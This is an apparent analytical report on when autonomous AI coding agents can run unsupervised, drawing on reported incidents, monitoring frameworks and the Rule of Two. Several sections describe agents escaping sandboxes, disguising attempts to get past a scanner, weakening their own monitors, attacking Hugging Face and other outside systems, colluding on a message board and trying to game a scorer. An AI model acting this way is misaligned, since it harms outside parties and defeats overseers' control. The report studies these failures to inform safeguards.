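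In the first case, the value of the morning review depends on whether the agent's actions take effect before it. If the agent can only propose code on a separate branch, the code does nothing until someone accepts it, so the review works like an approval. But if the agent empties a database at eight in the evening, the review comes too late to prevent it.

A user at the keyboard may accept every request out of habit, without judging them. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping, and add that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually leading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A company can test its staff for this by inserting a request they should refuse, as Anthropic's vendor did with its paid testers.

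Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system, so on their scale a model can be the approver. But a company that counts a monitoring model as a supervisor may count the same safeguard twice, once as a classifier with a known miss rate and again as the person who would catch its misses. Agents can also interfere with their monitors. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, in October 2026, OpenAI said agents had weakened its internal monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a newer model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts if they see both the reasoning and the actions, but doubts this will last. If a monitor alerts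 a person who responds within minutes, the run is partly supervised, but only for the harms the monitor detects.

An off switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. But someone can be watching and still be unable to stop the agent. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) describes an agent that deleted more than 200 emails while its user, Yue, typed orders to stop. She had given it a safety instruction, but the software dropped it when shortening the conversation, as Claude Code can also do. Her orders to stop were messages to the model, which didn't act on them in time. Watching an agent counts as supervision only if the watcher can stop it without its cooperation.

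### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised agents before auto mode existed. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. An 11-hour overnight run was therefore far outside normal interactive use at the time.

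As people gained experience with Claude Code, they approved fewer actions individually and interrupted more often. New users ran it with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users who had reached 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

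That is plausible for some of them. An interruption shows that someone was present during that turn, but the 91 percent of turns without an interruption include some that a user watched and was satisfied with and some that nobody watched. The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent).

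Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This safeguard is useful during the day, when someone can answer, but at night the agent either stops work until morning or, if it has learned not to ask, continues without asking.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. It estimated that 73 percent had a person involved in some way and that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that average rate, an overnight run of 400 calls would include about three irreversible actions. These estimates are rough because Claude classified single calls without seeing the rest of each customer's system. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than in the simplest (87 percent), even though complex tasks probably leave more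 room for error.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI designed a model to work alone for very long periods, and learned from it what long unsupervised runs can involve. The company announced around May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It gave employees limited access to the model and monitored their use.

During this period, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one case, it was instructed to post the results of an experiment only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but it instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results publicly on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it. Earlier models had given up at the same point. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner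 blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the next one and wrote in its comments that it was getting around the scanner.

Several layers of defence were in place, including a sandbox, a scanner and checks on individual actions, but none of them checked where the run as a whole was heading. People noticed the problems because access was limited and monitored. OpenAI doesn't say how many failures there were or how long each took to discover.

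OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, because models got worse at this as a run went on. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, and gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated every miss as low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The rating is reasonable for the damage done, but the safeguards still failed by missing the command, and a similar one might not time out.

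OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It did not give a miss rate or false positive rate for the new monitor, but said that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

### How acceptable steps add up

A check on single actions can fail over a long run in at least three ways, even if each of its decisions is reasonable.

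Small risks accumulate over many actions. Suppose the shop allows any action with less than a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm. If the agent takes 400 actions that each carry a 0.5 percent chance, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

The meaning of an action can also depend on earlier ones. The agent might read a configuration file to find the test database's address, then write a summary of the settings for colleagues, then publish the project's documentation. Each step is a normal part of the job. If the summary includes a live key and sits in the documentation folder, the third step makes the key public. A check of the third step alone would show only that the agent is publishing documentation.

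A persistent agent also learns from refusals. If it tries a different approach after each one, it is in effect searching for whatever the check misses. A check that keeps no record of earlier attempts treats the twentieth like the first, even though 19 refusals are strong evidence that the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't.

Trajectory monitoring addresses all three problems by evaluating an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. But the monitor has to process a very long record, and a harmful pattern may become clear only after several steps have taken effect. If the pattern is spread across many agents, each agent's record may look ordinary.

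### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, it also found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describe the incident. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

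The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an internal service they all shared. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure, and by 19 July they had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat. OpenAI found that the program never ran the check the agents were trying to pass, so their attempts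 gained them nothing.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept going although they had little chance of success.

The agents also treated each other's messages as permission. One agent hesitated because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although no person had approved anything. Some agents refused to take part, so the models' training had not failed completely.

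#### Who noticed, and when

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down the shared service, and staff found signs of a break-in | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
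| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm at OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the connection |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack about nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board.

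The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI had interpreted the activity as part of a test of the models' abilities. If so, the mistake is understandable, because when the task is to attack software, an attack on the wrong software looks much like normal work. The alarm worked, but the people who received it lacked a clear rule for telling the two apart.

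#### Which layers were in place

| Layer | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Training | Present, but earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts |
| Sandbox and network limits | Present, and wrongly believed to be sufficient |
| Separation between agents | Wrongly believed to be in place |
| Misuse classifiers | Deliberately switched off |
| Product instructions and automated action review | Absent |
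| Monitors that read the model's reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, absent here |
| Security alarms | Present and working, but staff let the tests continue |

The limits on internet access and the separation between agents depended on the same shared service, so its flaws undermined both apparent layers. The common cause of this correlated failure is obvious, whereas researchers have to estimate the overlaps between classifiers statistically. OpenAI's main security lesson was that controls must overlap and be independent of each other.

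OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Automated review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested, and the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these results itself, calls some of them preliminary, and had improved its monitors with hindsight. An extra alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted decisively on the alarms in June.

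OpenAI has since put untrusted code in more isolated sandboxes, added a second, independent layer of network limits, and restricted or replaced shared services. It now requires reasoning monitors on its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It has also set rules on who must respond to an alarm and who can stop a run, and is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

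The independent investigation does not cover the warning signs in May and June, because OpenAI limited its scope to 7 to 13 July. Under agreements announced in November, the evaluation group METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, but in Anthropic's tests the barrier was missing. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models had internet access by mistake during cybersecurity tests. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises them:

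- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

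People wrongly relied on one layer, isolation from the internet. Everything else in such a test depends on that layer, because a model can attack a fictional company harmlessly only if it can't reach a real one. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run could have exposed a simple configuration error. This check would have done little against OpenAI's agents, which started without internet access and found a way to get it.

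Training offered some protection in two of the four cases, because one model tried to abort and another backed off. But each had either already gone too far or had no working way to stop. OpenAI's impossible tasks also lacked a working way to stop. An agent needs a working way to abandon a task, and a person or program that responds when it does.

Hindustan Times reports when the incidents were disclosed, but not when they happened or who noticed them, so it is unclear how long it took to discover them.

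### Tests are not ordinary use

Most of these failures happened in conditions that customers would not normally encounter. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, some agents had far more computation for reasoning than its products allow, and a fifth of the tasks may have had no solution. We can't use the July incident to estimate how often a coding agent with its normal safeguards will attack someone. We also can't conclude that the normal safeguards would have worked, because the evidence for that comes from replays.

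The email deletions, by contrast, happened in ordinary use. They required only a lost instruction and an agent with permission to delete, not a broken sandbox or an exceptional model. They are a closer comparison for the web shop than the attack on Hugging Face.

Incident counts don't provide a failure rate either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. That 8 percent rise could reflect more agents, more attention from journalists or more failures. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of models manipulating people to get results, known as social engineering, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell how much more prone to it Mythos 5 is without knowing how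 many runs each model had.

### Disclosures since September

OpenAI's later disclosures suggest that the July incident was not isolated. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Later review is the only supervision left when an agent runs unsupervised, and such a delay means that this review had also failed for months.

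On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. According to Infobae, the state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had made only 27 cases public. OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing in September, after another agent escaped during a training run, but the state alleges that the pause lasted only five days. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI has investigated openly, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Anthropic's incidents support the claim about other labs, but the lawsuit is mainly about whether OpenAI monitored its agents adequately and acted on warning signs.

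Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent did this after a context reset, in which it lost its working record of the conversation. It never ran the scripts or sent any email. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying that the behaviour "might be rooted in" training that teaches models to resist prompt injection, though the company is uncertain.

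If that explanation is right, one safeguard helped cause the behaviour that another would have had to stop. The agent didn't run the scripts, so it is also unclear whether any safeguard worked. A check that skips file edits, as Claude Code's auto mode does inside a project, would have let an agent write such a script and could have intervened only when the agent tried to run it.

OpenAI published another post on the limits of testing on 3 December. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), the company now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. A model may recognise a fixed test and adjust its answers. Deliberate provocation can reveal new problems, but only monitoring of real use can show how often they occur in real work. In the Hugging Face case, the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running.

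## Conditions for letting an agent run unsupervised

The web shop's developer can't supervise the agent while she sleeps, so whatever protects the shop overnight has to be in place before she goes home. She could reasonably look for seven conditions:

1. The worst loss the agent can cause has a tolerable limit.
2. The shop can undo harmful actions.
3. The agent doesn't combine untrusted input, sensitive access and outward effects.
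4. Someone has tested the safeguards on runs as long as the real one.
5. An alarm leads to a stop before the harm occurs.
6. If a safeguard fails, the agent stops.
7. A named person answers for the result.

How much she needs each of them depends on how often a dangerous action gets through and what it can damage.

### Ten dangerous actions in 30 nights

Suppose auto mode's classifier checks 1,000 actions during a long overnight run, and the agent attempts something dangerous once in every 500. This attempt rate is invented. Anthropic's tests measured how many dangerous actions the classifier misses, not how often Claude attempts them in ordinary work. With the 17 percent miss rate from March, the expected number of dangerous actions that get through is:

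1,000 × 1/500 × 0.17 = 0.34 a night

That makes about 10 missed dangerous actions in 30 nights. If the misses are independent, at least one occurs on 29 percent of nights, and a month without any is very unlikely.

The estimate of 10 dangerous actions a month is proportional to its inputs. The 95 percent interval for the miss rate, about 8 to 30 percent, gives 5 to 18 a month. At the 70 percent miss rate that Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests, there would be about 42. If attempts were ten times rarer, the original estimate would fall to about one. If the agent makes one further attempt after each block, and the classifier is no better at catching the retry, the estimate rises from 10 to nearly 19.

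What the shop loses depends on what these actions can reach. Suppose they divide evenly among three kinds, with the invented losses below.

| Dangerous action | Loss with the classifier alone | Precaution | Loss with the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites colleagues' code | $3,000 | Backup of the repository | $100 to restore it |
| Empties another team's database | $20,000 | Narrower credentials that don't open that database | None |
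| Sends configuration files to a stranger | $100,000 | Sandbox that allows only listed sites, and no live keys in the files | $5,000 if the sandbox fails, otherwise none |

With the classifier alone, the expected loss over 30 nights is about $418,000, because the classifier misses about 3.4 dangerous actions of each kind, and one of each kind would cause a total loss of $123,000. With all the precautions, and a sandbox that fails one time in 100, the expected loss is about $510. The agent still attempts as many dangerous actions, and the classifier still misses about 10 of them, but only about 3.4 do any damage, a third as many as before. The expected loss falls about 800-fold. Halving the classifier's miss rate would only halve it.

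The average doesn't show that a sandbox with a mistake in its settings fails every time, rather than one time in 100, until someone corrects it. In that case, the shop is better protected if it has removed the live keys, because that caps each leak at $5,000 whether or not the sandbox works.

### A tolerable limit on the worst loss

This kind of limit holds at any attempt rate, so the shop doesn't have to estimate that rate correctly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. A classifier can make that outcome less likely but can't rule it out. OpenAI therefore advises companies never to rely only on advisory checks, such as a reviewing model, to prevent effects that must not happen automatically.

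An agent meets the condition if it works on a copy of the repository, in a container with no internet access, and its only password is for a disposable test database. At worst, it wastes a night's work. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic tells users to run it only in isolated environments of this kind.

The shop's original arrangement fails because the agent can find the live payment key. A spending limit on the key would help but wouldn't prevent every kind of loss. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but the payment commits the company to a contract that nobody told the agent to sign.

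A limit may not hold. In July, OpenAI thought its sandboxes were sealed. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found further cases in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. The shop should therefore choose limits that keep losses tolerable even if one barrier fails.

Whether a loss is tolerable also depends on who bears it. The developer can accept the risk to her own branch, but she can't accept a risk to another team's database on that team's behalf.

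### Actions the shop can undo

If the shop can restore whatever the agent damages, a mistake means hours of repair instead of a permanent loss. Edits on a separate branch meet this condition, but an email to a customer, a payment or a leaked file does not.

By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files from before the session. A separate check covers the deletion of critical folders, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers, so an unattended run continues without the deletion.

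Even reading can be irreversible. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive customer records and drafts a reply. A person can refuse to send the reply, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them through another permitted route.

A backup also helps only if someone uses it in time. If the shop keeps seven nightly backups and the agent corrupts the order records without anyone noticing, all seven copies are corrupt after a week. By then the shop may have shipped goods to the wrong addresses, which restoring a backup can't undo. An agent with administrator access could also delete the backups themselves. To rely on this condition, the shop needs copies that the agent can't reach, a trial restoration, and a retention period longer than the time it takes to notice damage.

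### The Rule of Two

Prompt injection calls for a condition of its own because an attacker chooses the action, which makes past attempts a poor guide to the next one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
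- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes the state of a system or communicates with the outside.

An attacker can steal data by injection only if the planted text reaches the agent and the agent can both read something valuable and send it out. Meta illustrates this with an email assistant that reads spam, searches the inbox and sends messages. Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft, so developers can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it where there is no private data, or require a person to check any draft to a recipient who isn't on a trusted list.

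A research assistant that browses arbitrary websites meets the rule if it runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. The overnight coding agent breaks the rule because it reads forum pages, can find keys in private files, and uploads code. The developer could remove property A by downloading the payment library's documentation before she leaves and switching off other web access, but this works only if she also trusts every software package the agent installs.

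The rule allows a fresh session to have a different pair of properties, so a job can be split into two sessions. But if the agent saves notes from a forum page and reads them in the second session, that session is also exposed to untrusted text. Meta also describes a one-way switch within a session, in which the agent browses first and then loses the ability to communicate externally when it gains access to internal systems.

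Under Meta's rule, an agent should not operate autonomously if its task needs all three properties. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta is researching whether oversight agents could fill that role, and concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background work, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The overnight run is that kind of work. It is doubtful that auto mode's classifier would count as reliable validation, because the published injection tests provide so little information about it.

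The rule's larger weakness is that it addresses only one cause of harm. Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent that reads data only from trusted authors but can change live internal systems. The agent satisfies the rule because it has only properties B and C, yet it could take those systems down by mistake, without any attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

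### Tests as long as the real run

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or supervised by a person. A safeguard that works for ten minutes may fail in the ninth hour, after Claude Code has shortened the conversation several times and the agent has been refused dozens of times.

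The tests also need to cover the whole agent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing a model in isolation misses risks that appear only when it interacts with tools, memory and outside data. The paper's release includes records of 10,796 complete runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, including attacks with and without defences. Those runs are as long as the real ones for an assistant that writes reports. Anthropic's March tests of auto mode don't meet this condition for an overnight job, because they assessed single actions.

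The shop could run one especially useful test itself. The developer would state a restriction in her first message, let a practice run continue until Claude Code drops that message from the conversation, and then give the agent a reason to break the restriction.

Long tests can reveal faults that come from the length of a run, but they are expensive, and there are never enough of them to show that a disaster is rare enough to accept. By the 3/n rule, 30 nights without an incident show only that the incident rate is below about 10 percent a night. Ten copies running in parallel for a month without an incident would supply 300 nights and lower the limit to 1 percent, but copies of the same job are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real limit would be higher.

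### Alarms that arrive in time

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, sets out response times for the company's own research. Monitoring starts with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

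OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging something concerning. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause can therefore come an hour after detection, and even longer after the action itself if the monitors are slow to detect it.

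The 20 percent overhead applies only to the inference compute (used to run models rather than train them) that OpenAI monitors. If a company monitored half of its inference, its total inference compute would rise by about 10 percent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share it monitors, and says that the cost reflects internal research and that it won't pass this cost on to customers. The shop can't assume that anyone at OpenAI would be paged about the shop's overnight run.

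An agent can do a lot in an hour. At 1,000 actions in eleven hours, the shop's agent would take about 90 actions before the stop, and a single action can empty a database. If 1,200 agents, as many as used the message board in July, worked at the same pace, they would take more than 100,000 actions in that hour.

The same response time could be more than enough against a slower attack, such as the one in July, which lasted for days. The rules are therefore suited to stopping harm that builds up over many steps, but offer little protection against a single destructive command.

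The shop could have the software pause the run automatically and leave the review until morning, but this is practical only for a few serious kinds of alarm. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4 percent, it wrongly blocks about one in every 250 harmless actions. If each wrong block ended the run, a job that started at seven in the evening would stop, on average, before ten.

For an unattended run, it is better to hold consequential actions for review. The agent can prepare an email, a merge or a change to a live database, but the software carries it out only after someone reviews it in the morning, so even a slow alarm goes off before the action can do harm.

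The stop also has to be complete, so whoever responds needs to both end the task and cancel the agent's credentials. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a valid access token with another service, while cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

None of this helps if the monitors miss an action. Some of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including Anthropic's, showing that such reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

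### A failed safeguard stops the agent

If the classifier crashes and the agent continues without it, the shop is relying on an untested arrangement. Auto mode handles the simplest case well because it fails closed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can also end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server.

Other parts of Claude Code are more permissive. If the classifier is unavailable when a subagent finishes, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work. By default, Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and one of the user's "allow" rules may approve the retry with no prompt. A team that relies on the sandbox to limit damage needs the strict setting, which turns these retries off. Repeated blocks also don't end a run that has no terminal.

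Stopping the agent can also do damage. If it has removed the old payment library but not finished installing the new one, stopping it could leave the shop unable to take payments. This matters much less if the agent works on a separate branch, where a half-finished change doesn't affect customers.

A more serious objection is that safeguards can fail without any visible sign. A classifier that has started to allow everything still appears to be working normally. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened their own monitors. The shop could test the classifier every hour by submitting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, and stop the run if the classifier allows it.

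### A named person who answers for the result

Somebody has to decide what loss is tolerable, respond to alarms and explain any damage to the teams affected. OpenAI recommends that companies record an accountable owner for every agent, along with the systems it can reach. For each agent in production, they should also document who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent, and the conditions for letting it resume. OpenAI suggests practising the response to an incident, such as an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before granting an agent broad autonomy.

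The shop would meet this condition if the developer approved the list of what the agent can reach and a colleague on call could cancel its credentials. Accepting a warning isn't enough, because the person may not know what the agent can reach in a later session. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all checks. The first time someone starts an interactive session with it enabled, they see a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for the agent's actions. Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

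Naming a responsible person doesn't prevent anything by itself, and a company might do it mainly to have someone to blame. OpenAI had people on call in June, but they had no clear rule for when to stop a test.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think no set of conditions would be enough. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

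"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" divides AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on how the program runs to one that writes and runs new code. It then considers how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For some, such as efficiency, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For safety and security, the risk rises with autonomy, and the paper finds no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify that risk.

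Mitchell and colleagues make an argument that bears directly on the seven conditions. They argue that people can write rules only for the processes they foresee, but an agent that creates its own code can create processes outside those rules. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. As an example, they cite a 1980 warning that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. People discovered that it was false by checking one warning system against another.

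It is unclear whether the overnight agent counts as fully autonomous. The highest level in the paper's table covers any model that creates and executes new code, which every coding agent does. The text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that stays inside a sandbox would not qualify. On this definition, an agent's status depends on whether its constraints hold, and OpenAI's agents became fully autonomous in July when they escaped. The paper relies on a review of products and literature, not on measured failure rates, so it doesn't show how often agents will escape.

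The usual reply is that human review may be the weaker safeguard, as it was in Anthropic's study of paid testers. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* discusses the underlying problem, which is that people tend to rely too much on AI output. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is overseeing the system.

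The reply is a convincing criticism of approving every command, but Mitchell and colleagues are defending a broader kind of control, with reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on what it can do. A person who sets those boundaries in advance, holds consequential actions until morning and can cancel the agent's credentials keeps a good deal of control without approving anything overnight. The people who exposed the false missile warning were comparing independent evidence, which is very different from approving one request after another.

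### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

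- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action, except that for remote biometric identification it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Running a high-risk system unattended would still be hard to reconcile with the article unless someone could learn of a problem and intervene during the run. The requirement that the system can be halted in a safe state also goes further than the off switches in most discussions of agents, because it rules out a stop that leaves the work dangerously half done.

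These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for many systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act apply from 2 December 2027, and those for others are postponed into 2028. An agent that ranks job applicants would be on the list, but one that rewrites a web shop's payment code probably isn't.

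American guidance remains voluntary. The October guidance from three US agencies is for AI developers, not their customers. NIST, the US standards agency, has an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its AI centre has summarised public comments on how to secure them. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The bill would concern only the last power in Article 14.

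### Necessary conditions and substitutes

Some conditions matter more than others, and some can substitute for others. The table gives a judgement on each condition, based on the evidence above, and compares that condition with what Claude Code's auto mode provides.

| Condition | Can something else replace it? | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable limit on loss | No | Only if the user adds a sandbox and removes sensitive keys |
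| Reversible actions | Yes, by holding the action for review or using disposable data | Partly; version control covers project edits |
| Rule of Two | Yes, by reviewing every outward effect | Not enforced |
| Long tests | Partly, by a lower limit on loss | Published tests mostly cover single actions or short tasks |
| Timely alarm | Yes, by holding consequential actions | Blocks actions, but its notifications need someone to read them |
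| Stop on failure | Not for whatever enforces the limit on loss | Denies unreviewed actions but may continue the run |
| Named person | No | Left to the user or company |

A low limit on loss makes most of the other conditions less pressing. An untested agent with a slow alarm may be acceptable in a sealed container that holds only a copy of the code. But a more accurate classifier can't realistically make up for an intolerable loss. To reduce the shop's expected monthly loss to $510 through accuracy alone, the classifier would have to miss only about one dangerous action in 4,800. By the 3/n rule, showing that would take more than 14,000 dangerous test cases without a single miss, while Anthropic's set of real overeager actions had only 52.

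OpenAI's Codex comes closer than Claude Code to limiting losses by default because of its sandbox, although its automated reviewer can let a command run outside it. Microsoft's FIDES comes closest to enforcing the Rule of Two, provided that developers have labelled their tools correctly. On the published evidence, none of these products meets all seven conditions as installed. A developer can supply most of what is missing with an hour's work on keys, backups and network access before she leaves, but she would still have to ask her colleagues how large a loss they would accept.
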